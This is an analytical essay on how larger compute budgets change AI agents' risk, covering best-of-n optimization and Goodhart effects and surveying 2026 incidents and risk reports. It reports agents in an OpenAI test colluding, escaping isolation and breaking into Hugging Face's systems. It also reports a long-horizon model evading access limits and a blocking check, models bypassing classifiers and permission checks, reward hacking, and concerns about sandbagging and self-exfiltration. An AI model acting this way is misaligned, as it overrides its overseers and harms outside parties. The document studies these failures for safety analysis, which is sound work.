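Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a sign that AI companies can make AI very good at anything they can test conclusively, including the work of making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The NanoGPT runs give some reason to doubt this, since the contest involves making better AI and has a clear score. The agents could test their ideas as often as they liked, but they had few good ones. The test was also noisy, whereas Lean either accepts a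 proof or rejects it.

That evidence comes from models that are no longer the best. Fable 5's results suggest that better models can benefit from much longer runs. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that more computation and data also raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierML, another benchmark.

A deployer with money to spend may gain more from a better model than from more tokens, and a weaker model can cost more per success. In tests on robot tasks, *OpenRUA* (2026) found that Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time at $11.20 per success, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time at $93.30 per success, about eight times as much. Sonnet 5 cost less per token but took about four times as many steps.

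## How larger budgets affect an agent's conduct

A larger budget lets an agent solve more tasks, but it also lets the agent consider more ways to raise its score, including some its deployer would object to. How much this matters depends largely on the kind of errors in the score.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

A deployer can spend more by using best-of-n, which means having a model make n independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers measure the optimization pressure this applies as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. For each answer, they divide the probability that best-of-n selects it by the probability that the model gives it in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the selected answers.

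For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n attempts lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), because one attempt must land there and the other n − 1 below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A thousand attempts give 5.9 nats and a million give 12.8, so the thousandfold larger budget adds only about 6.9.

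Even the formula's value can be too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example equivalent to a model with two equally likely answers. The true divergence in that example never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many attempts the model makes, while the formula's value keeps growing. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) accordingly treats the formula as an upper bound. The gap comes from repeated answers, so it should be small for long pieces of work that are seldom identical.

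The pressure's effect on the quality of the work depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each attempt's score is its true value plus an error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the largest among 1,000 attempts is about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest among a million is about 4.9, or 1.5 times as large. If errors follow a power law with an exponent of 2, an error twice as large is a quarter as common, so the largest error grows with the square root of the number of attempts. The largest among a million attempts is then about 32 times as large as the largest among 1,000.

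The table shows the average true value of the winning attempt in an illustrative case. True values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors are independent of them. The normal errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law errors are all at least 1 and exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Attempts | Pressure (nats) | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, power-law errors |
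|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A deployer can pay for many attempts at a task and keep the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, half of every gain in the score is real, so paying for more attempts keeps producing better work. If the errors follow a power law, 10 attempts help but 1,000 are almost useless, because the largest error among 1,000 is typically around 40, while the best true value is only about 3. The attempt with the largest error then gets the highest score, regardless of its quality. The 1,000 attempts cost 100 times as much as the 10 and produce worse work with a much higher score.

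### Heavy tails and true value

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in an early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. They used a large one in place of human judgment and trained other models to imitate it. When they selected answers by an imitator's score, the large model's score at first rose and then fell, following

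R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the imitator. They settled on this curve using up to 1,000 attempts, and it held in a later test with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows so slowly with the number of attempts that, if quality peaked at 1,000 attempts, it would take about 50 billion to make the selected answers no better than unselected ones. A deployer using best-of-n with such a proxy would waste money long before getting anything worse than the model's ordinary work.

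Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that power-law errors can make the score and the true value negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. Their rough rule for such errors is that if the score has a correlation of 0.9 with a true value that cannot exceed a fixed maximum, selecting a smaller share than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

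The true value can have a heavy tail too. If very large successes are more common than very large errors, selecting hard for high scores works very well, because a huge score is then most likely to be a real success. This may describe some searches for scientific discoveries, especially when a computer can check the answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors have the heavier tail, selecting for ever-higher scores eventually gives results no better than the model's ordinary behavior.

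That is useless to the deployer, but not necessarily harmful to anyone else. Selection makes things worse than usual only if the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where errors average zero at every level of true value but have thicker tails at the lower levels. Selecting for a high score then drives the true value down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a similar dependence that drives the true value to zero. Tampering with a test plausibly produces errors of this kind, since it can give an agent a perfect score for no useful work.

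Kwa and colleagues found some reassuring evidence about ordinary reward models. They tested two open-source models on tens of thousands of pieces of text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for text with extremely high scores and found only modest scores. However, their guarantee that true value keeps rising requires errors to be independent of true value, and they thought this assumption was probably false in practice.

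Many agents have a score with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of tests passed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the runaway errors their proofs describe. That bound does not limit harm, though. An agent can score at most 100% for getting its program to pass, but if it damages a shared system in the process, the damage could cost far more than the program was worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly point out that the true goal may have a long tail of bad outcomes even if the score has no long tail.

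### Why agents can escape the logarithm

Best-of-n is unlikely to find a plan that the model would produce much less often than once in n attempts. An agent can do better because it works in steps and builds on what succeeded. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. Best-of-n would need about 10 billion attempts to get the whole plan. An agent that can tell whether each step worked needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. The original model had a one-in-10-billion chance of producing that plan, which corresponds to about 23 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

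The agent loses this advantage if it cannot recognize progress until the end. Many computer tasks give feedback along the way, such as whether a program runs or a file opens.

Gao and colleagues measured how far training moved a model from its starting point, using KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the last one produced, and the divergence grew with roughly the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n samples, to achieve the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. KL divergence alone therefore can't show whether a long agent run is safe or dangerous.

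With heavy-tailed errors, an agent can raise its average score a lot while diverging very little from the original model. Suppose a tampered result scores 1 million, and the original model would produce one only once in a trillion runs. An agent that tampers in one run out of 1,000 raises its average score by about 1,000. Its divergence from the original model is about 0.02 nats, because it behaves normally in the other 999 runs. Kwa and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that a penalty on KL divergence cannot by itself guarantee good results.

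Agents also change their surroundings. Tools and notes that an agent makes early in a run are available at every later step, and an agent may be able to alter the thing its score measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version of this with a system that recommends content to a user whose preferences shift toward whatever they have already seen. The score was based on an underestimate of how fast those preferences would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version with the highest score, 61,099, reached only 986 on the true goal. The best version on that goal reached 56,539.

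Some of these problems may not appear in tests with ordinary budgets. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law. They begin to appear roughly in sequence as optimization increases, starting with selection for random noise and ending with strategies that actively work against the measure. The summer of 2026 was a practical test of how agents behave with budgets far above the usual ones.

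### The July 2026 incident

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran agents in isolated environments, without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, without being told to, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

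OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

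The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found another way to work out the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about this imagined check. OpenAI says in many cases agents kept going for days after they had the correct answer, without improving their scores.

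The deployer's stopping rule would have ended those runs early, because more tokens could no longer raise the chance of success. But a person or program has to apply the rule while the agent is working. OpenAI had given the agents large budgets in advance, and the agents had not detected that they had already succeeded.

OpenAI traced the incident mainly to agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort. According to its technical report, the company gave agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than its products offer. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment and eventually join the exchange of messages.

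Task difficulty also mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be exploited in the intended way.

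Agents also pooled their budgets. The agent that started the main exchange handed its work to another with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments between agents while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents running out of budget agreed, sometimes under pressure from others, to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the rest useful information.

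A spending cap on each agent would therefore have limited the group only weakly. If 1,000 agents have $100 each and share what they learn, each agent can benefit from up to $100,000 of searching without exceeding its own cap. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run.

The budgets don't seem to have ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, since the agents had not discussed any approaching limit. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

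### Separating effort from the other causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." Effort was one of several causes, and its contribution is hard to isolate.

Agents with larger budgets may misbehave more partly because longer runs give them more chances to do so. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of starting to misbehave in each million tokens of work. After 1 million tokens, 1% of agents will have misbehaved, and after 100 million, 63% will have, even though no agent became more inclined to misbehave during the run. Whether that inclination grows affects what a developer should fix. OpenAI found that agents turned to riskier methods over time, which suggests that the extra chances were not the whole explanation.

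Impossible tasks are a likely reason for that change. An agent with a solvable task finishes and leaves most of a large budget unspent, but one with an impossible task keeps going until it runs out of legitimate ideas, and every remaining way to raise its score is illegitimate. Satisficers have this problem too, because if no honest plan scores high enough to be accepted, they keep searching as a maximizer would.

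Contact between agents had a large effect too. Of the 533 agents active in the exchange during the main part of the attack, over 90% took part in it. Many had found the exchange while already looking for a way around their tasks, so they were not typical agents. But messages clearly changed what some of them did. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from an action it recognized as unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

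About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. This does not show that the unreleased model was more likely to misbehave, because the percentage also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. OpenAI's later review provides better evidence of a problem in the model's training. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

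Some training tasks were accidentally impossible. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to get outside access. In other cases, agents found an unauthorized way to complete a task and received a reward for it, which made them more likely to do it again. The agents in the July test thus had both large budgets and a learned tendency to look for ways around obstacles.

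The missing safeguards may have mattered most. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the same kind of test with the software and standing instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, this could cut the agents' tendency to break into outside systems more than 100-fold. This is much stronger evidence for the effect of safeguards than anything OpenAI published on the effect of effort, because it compares two setups on the same kind of task. Very long runs may still carry some risk. If the chance of misconduct rose in proportion to effort, working 100 times as long would cancel out a hundredfold reduction.

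An experiment to isolate the effect of effort would use one model with the same safeguards, keep the agents apart, vary only the budget, and report results for solvable and impossible tasks separately. OpenAI came fairly close to one part of this by varying token budgets. That is more informative than comparing long runs with short ones, because a run's length depends on how hard the task is. But agents in the July test could affect each other, so an agent with a small budget might have behaved differently because of what an agent with a large budget had posted.

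The causes also tend to occur together outside tests. AI companies have put their unreleased models, sometimes in very large groups, on problems that nobody had solved. Anyone predicting what will happen in such projects should count these conditions as part of the risk, but they would be misleading evidence about a customer who gives a released agent ten times the usual budget for a task it can finish.

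### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a different problem, with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then paused access because it kept working past limits that people had set.

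In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used in its tests. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later records.

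At $71 for an hour of agent work, the minimum average implied by OpenAI's October figures for its researchers, even a $100 budget would have been enough for the breach. Earlier models with the same assignment gave up on the public posting, and they usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of this kind. The new model went further because it was more persistent. A spending cap low enough to prevent the breach would also have prevented most useful work.

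In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automatic check blocked it, the model found a way past the check. It was open with the user about this, explaining in its comments what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer approving actions one at a time might have missed the purpose of the whole sequence.

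Some of the trouble arose because models forgot their instructions, which OpenAI found happened more often during long runs. When it trained the model to remember its instructions better, the model followed them for longer. Such failures also become more common as budgets grow, but an agent can break a rule it has lost track of without searching any harder for a high score.

OpenAI restored limited access after training the model further and adding new monitoring, and reported no serious breach in the several weeks that followed. People were still using a model built for long runs, so long runs alone did not make serious breaches inevitable.

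### Longer reasoning in controlled studies

The July incident gives the impression that agents become more single-minded as they work longer. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found nearly the opposite in a set of controlled tests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by behaving inconsistently. They had each model attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

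error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is the error that comes from differences between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Even within a single question or task, the longer half of a model's attempts were more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally successful. The researchers expect failures on long, complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

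That is evidence against the idea that more effort naturally turns a model into a determined maximizer. But the deployer sets the budget, and the model decides how much of it to use on a given attempt. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the models did better, and incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt within a fixed budget may be a sign that the model is lost, whereas a larger budget may let it notice a mistake and go back.

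A rich deployer can also pay for several attempts and combine them. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Suppose a model starts with squared bias of 1 and variance of 9, so that 90% of its error is incoherent. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.28 and the total error from 10 to 1.28, of which only 22% is incoherent. The deployer gets far fewer mistakes, and most of the remaining ones err in the same direction. Averaging is harder with an agent that acts in the world, since many actions can't be undone and averaged.

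An agent's misconduct can be purposeful even when its incoherence score is high. For example, an agent might cheat skillfully in one run out of ten and work honestly in the rest. If cheating counts as an error of 1 and honest work as 0, the average error is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Variance counts as incoherence, so 90% of the error is classed as incoherent, even though the agent pursues a high task score in an organized way whenever it cheats.

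Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the score and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it would cause most of the errors more capable models make. The July test had this problem, because an agent could pass without doing what the test was meant to measure. Even so, the agents were often disorganized. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

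Other studies have found that more reasoning can make particular flaws worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models became less accurate on some specially designed tasks as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The self-preservation result is based on one model's written answers to questions, so it is only weak evidence about what an agent would do to avoid a shutdown.

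*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined models' internal activity for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. In models trained with a flawed reward, longer reasoning could increase these signs, often well before the model gave its final answer. Models with entirely benign training showed no such increase. More reasoning amplified an existing fault, much as the long runs in July gave agents more time to use habits they had learned in training.

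## How risk adds up when a few deployments use most of the effort

A longer run can give an agent more chances to misbehave, but the danger from all agents together also depends on how many long runs there are. As before, let h(n) be the expected harm to other people from a deployment that uses n tokens. If N deployments use n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_N tokens, the total expected harm is

H = h(n₁) + h(n₂) + … + h(n_N)

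According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's August 2026 definition of risk was much the same: the expected total of unmitigated catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned computations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this is true as accounting, but he didn't know how to add up the harm or use the total.

Nobody has measured h for a real agent either. But knowing its shape, meaning how quickly harm grows with effort, is enough to tell whether the median deployer's budget is a good guide to the total harm.

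### Four possible shapes

The lognormal curve fitted to Vantage's data (σ = 2.07) can serve as an illustrative stand-in for the distribution of effort per task, although it describes developers' total spending over about half a month.

If harm is proportional to n^a, and n is lognormal with parameter σ, then harm is also lognormal, with parameter aσ. The top 1% of deployments then account for Φ(aσ − 2.326) of the harm, and the bottom half account for Φ(−aσ). The average harm per deployment is e^(a²σ²/2) times the median.

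| How harm grows | Share from top 1% | Share from bottom half | Average harm as a multiple of the median deployment's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of effort | 10% | 15% | 1.7 |
| In proportion to effort | 40% | 2% | 8.5 |
| With the square of effort | 96% | 0.002% | about 5,300 |
| Only above 1,000 times the median effort | 100% | 0% | the median causes none |

In the square-root case, the median is a fairly good guide to total harm. Multiplying the median deployment's harm by the number of deployments underestimates the total by a factor of only 1.7.

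If harm is proportional to effort, total harm depends only on the total number of tokens used. A thousand runs of 1 million tokens are as harmful as one run of 1 billion. The relevant figure is then the mean, which is 8.5 times the median on this curve.

If harm grows with the square of effort, about 17 deployments in a million cause half of the total harm. A sample of 10,000 deployments would probably include none of them, so finding no harm in that sample would be weak evidence of safety.

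In the last case, the threshold of 1,000 times the median is 3.34 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, so about 420 deployments in a million exceed it. Cutting the other deployments' budgets would not change that number. Halving the budgets of those 420 would put about 300 of them below the threshold.

These results depend on how unequal spending is. With the σ of 1.53 from Jellyfish's data, the top 1% account for 6%, 21% and 77% of the harm in the first three cases, and only about three deployments in a million exceed the threshold. The share above the threshold falls more than a hundredfold because it depends entirely on the far end of the curve, where the data is least informative.

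The relationship between effort and harm probably varies by type of harm. If an agent can find a trick for $50, most of the damage occurs at low effort, and further spending adds little. If the chance of misconduct per token is constant, harm would at first grow roughly in proportion to effort. OpenAI found that agents turned to riskier methods as they worked longer, which suggests that harm grows faster than effort, at least on tasks they couldn't complete.

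The sum also assumes that deployments don't affect each other. When agents pool their work, as they did in OpenAI's July test, n should be the effort of the whole group, which may cross the threshold even if no single agent comes close.

### Access and stakes

High budgets tend to go to important tasks, and agents on those tasks often have access to more valuable systems. The analysis so far leaves this out, because it assumes that two deployments with the same effort carry the same risk.

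Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expected a substantial part of this risk to come from use of its models inside the company. That is where a model is likely to get many of its most powerful kinds of access first, where it can most easily obtain large amounts of computing power, and where sabotage could most affect the future of AI.

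In August, Anthropic divided each type of risk into the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This division also works for a single deployment. If the chance is proportional to effort, n, and the possible damage grows with the square root of effort, expected harm grows as n^1.5. On the σ = 2.07 curve, the top 1% of deployments then account for 78% of the expected harm, compared with 40% if harm were proportional to effort.

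The third factor can work in the opposite direction, because a company may supervise its most expensive runs more closely than its routine ones. If the unprevented fraction were inversely proportional to the square root of effort, it would cancel the increase in possible damage, and the top 1% would again account for 40%.

It is uncertain whether the largest runs get that much supervision. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for voluntary reports. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

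### Harm that nobody can undo

If a harm is reversible, a developer can learn from early incidents and prevent later ones. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argued in August that a misaligned model used internally would probably make several attempts at reversible harm, many of which would occur where the company monitors its agents. Staff would probably detect at least one attempt and then fix the problem.

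Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. Fifty attempts would all escape detection only about 0.5% of the time, but a single attempt would escape 90% of the time. The argument is therefore weak if one attempt is enough. Mowshowitz doubts that staff would catch a model before it succeeded once, partly because the warning signs might look like misconduct that the company already tolerates.

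Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm, which it thinks would most likely come from a model copying itself to outside computers or running unmonitored on the company's own. It expects to stop either in time. Mowshowitz was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves to outside computers.

An irreversible disaster can happen only once, so adding up the expected harm from each deployment overstates the total. If deployment i has an independent probability pᵢ of causing a disaster that does D dollars of damage, the expected harm is

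D·[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)]

When the probabilities are small, this is close to D times their sum. If each of the 420 deployments above the threshold had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the disaster, their combined chance would be 4.1%. A single deployment with a 4.1% chance would be as dangerous as all 420 together.

### Where published assessments rely on cost

In its February report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could copy itself to an outside server and pay for its own computing. One reason for doubt was that the copy might run out of money and shut down. This limit doesn't depend on how much customers usually spend, because the model itself would have to pay. Anthropic rated the limit as weak, which seems right, since the copy might also steal computing power.

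Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes cost in its danger threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (within a factor of five)." If a researcher cost $500,000 a year, an agent that did the same work could cost up to $2.5 million a year and still count.

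A company in a close race might be willing to pay $5 million, especially if it couldn't hire another researcher as good. The price limit could also become outdated quickly. If costs fell tenfold in a year, an agent that cost 50 times as much as a researcher at the start of the year would be within the limit by the end.

A dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automation would also meet Anthropic's threshold. This test applies whatever the agents cost, so a company could meet it while paying far more than five times the human price. But Anthropic notes that its indicators lag behind events. The price limit made no difference for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones.

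Other assessments make assumptions about who is paying. Anthropic considers individuals and small groups with limited resources for known chemical and biological weapons, and moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support, for new weapons. An ordinary budget is relevant to the first group because the concern is what someone can do with little money. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that tests with small budgets show how accessible a dangerous ability is, while tests with large budgets show what well-resourced actors could do.

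Anthropic also judged outside use of its models less risky than internal use, partly because it expected lower volume. Lower volume is a reason to expect less total harm from customers, but one customer with an exceptional project may still use far more effort than a typical Anthropic employee.

### Claims about average harm

Safety claims differ in how much they need to assume about the largest deployments. Some, such as Anthropic's overall risk ratings, concern the average harm per deployment or, equivalently, the total harm from a known number of deployments. Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

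The median budget supports a claim about average harm only if harm grows slowly with effort. If harm is proportional to effort, the claim requires data on mean spending. If harm rises faster than effort, it requires detailed information about the largest deployments, including what their agents can access.

In February, Anthropic took an approach consistent with this. It focused on Opus 4.6 because that was its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Most of the eight routes to catastrophe it examined were inside the company. It therefore started with its own heavy use rather than a typical customer's.

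### Claims about how often harm happens

Ordinary budgets more easily support a claim that few deployments cause harm. If harm requires more effort than the median deployment uses, at least half of all deployments are harmless. The mean gives a much stronger result. In Vantage's data, the median spend per developer was $23.71 and the mean was $149.98, so at most 0.63% of developers can have spent over 1,000 times the median. A larger group would by itself have pushed the mean above $149.98.

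This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, lognormal or not. If spending per task were just as unequal, and harm required 1,000 times the median spending, at least 99.37% of deployments would be harmless. That could still leave up to 6,300 harmful ones in a million. The 99.37% figure doesn't hold if the harm is cheap to cause.

Developers usually measure frequency directly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). The actions were attempts to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of the model's own.

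Longer runs give an agent more chances to misbehave, so even at this low rate, a job with 10,000 independent completions would more likely than not include such an event. A developer could make the figure more useful by reporting it separately for short and long runs.

Serious incidents can happen even when their rate is low and accurately measured. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and a later check of those found a fourth incident.

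A low rate of misbehavior is more reassuring when a model would have to misbehave many times to cause harm. In February, Anthropic estimated how many times that would be for each of its eight routes to catastrophe. A model would have to do slightly poor work very often to slow down safety research, but it might need only a few well-chosen actions to plant a security flaw for a later model to exploit.

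Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of harmful motives as a strong safeguard against the two routes to harm that need frequent misconduct, but only a moderate one against the three that need it rarely. A model's typical behavior is good evidence about harm that requires constant misbehavior, but weaker evidence about a single unusual run.

### Claims that no deployment will do it

The strongest claims are that a model cannot do something at all. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an inability argument as one showing that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. A spending cap is one such obstacle, so an inability argument cannot rely on the median deployer's budget.

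The largest deployment also tends to use more effort as the number of deployments grows, even if the median stays the same. On the σ = 2.07 curve, the largest of a million deployments would typically use about 19,000 times the median effort, and the largest of a billion about 250,000 times. The real figures could be higher, because the curve leaves out companies that put thousands of agents on one problem.

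Developers often run tests to show that a model can't do something, but every test has a limited budget. AISI found that no model could complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens, which would cost only $60 at $2 per million. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more.

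AISI has also run these simulations with a limit of 100 million tokens, or $200 at the same price. If the median task cost $1, about 0.5% of deployments on the σ = 2.07 curve would exceed that limit. Those deployments would account for 31% of the harm if harm were proportional to effort, and 94% if it grew with the square of effort. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit and expected it to keep improving with more tokens.

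The token budget used in testing can also affect forecasts of what AI agents can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In other AISI tests, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length about sevenfold. At the February rate, sevenfold growth would take about 13 months, so a deployer who spends $100 instead of $5 could be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

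Anthropic's September system card also uses fixed limits. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 had 300 turns per attempt. In half the attempts, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without full success. This raised its average score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16, so within that limit, stopping early made the test understate the model's ability only slightly.

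Anthropic ran another hacking test, ExploitGym, with time limits of two and six hours. The time limit can affect how models compare. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 started strongly against Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six.

The design of a test can matter as much as its budget. In one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 used a new setup to make a piece of code run 427 times faster, above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic set as the threshold for 40 hours of expert work. Under the standard setup, the model achieved less than half its best result, which would have left it below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was weaker for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model.

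A developer can argue more convincingly that a model can't do a task by showing that extra effort has stopped helping. In biology, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced ideas that expert reviewers considered new, and that its gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort." If those gaps also remained at much larger budgets, a rich deployer would gain little from a longer run. But the testers' effort was also limited, so the result suggests a plateau without proving it.

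More spending on testing would not solve some problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities to pursue hidden goals without detection. The reviewers objected that the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model and that some of its tests were too narrow. They also argued that observing a model's behavior cannot by itself give enough assurance for very high-stakes decisions.

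NIST, the US government's standards agency, made a more modest claim by including the budget. It reported that "within the 100M-token limit," Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

If the true success rate is one in ten, a deployer who pays for 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At $2 per million tokens, those attempts would cost no more than $4,400. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even so, the average of 17 steps is a poor guide to what Kimi K3 could do for an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

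## What limits the largest spenders

A deployer that can afford to keep trying still needs chips to run its agents, time for their experiments and people to direct them. Money buys more of these only slowly, if at all. Some of these shortages limit how much effort can go into a single run, while others only limit how many large runs a deployer can have at once.

### Chips, time and people

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for running agents and gives 1,000 of them to one problem. It can run at most 100 projects of that size at a time, but it could still expand any one of them a hundredfold. At $2 per chip-hour, the full set of chips provides $4.8 million of computing a day. Finding a dangerous plan that took $1 billion of computing would occupy every chip for about seven months. The number of chips therefore limits a single run, but that limit rises as companies add more. OpenAI noted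 that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025.

A single agent also has a top speed. If it writes 100 tokens a second, it needs 116 days to write a billion, however many chips the company owns. Extra chips let the company run more agents at once, which works well when only one attempt has to succeed, but much less well when each step depends on the one before.

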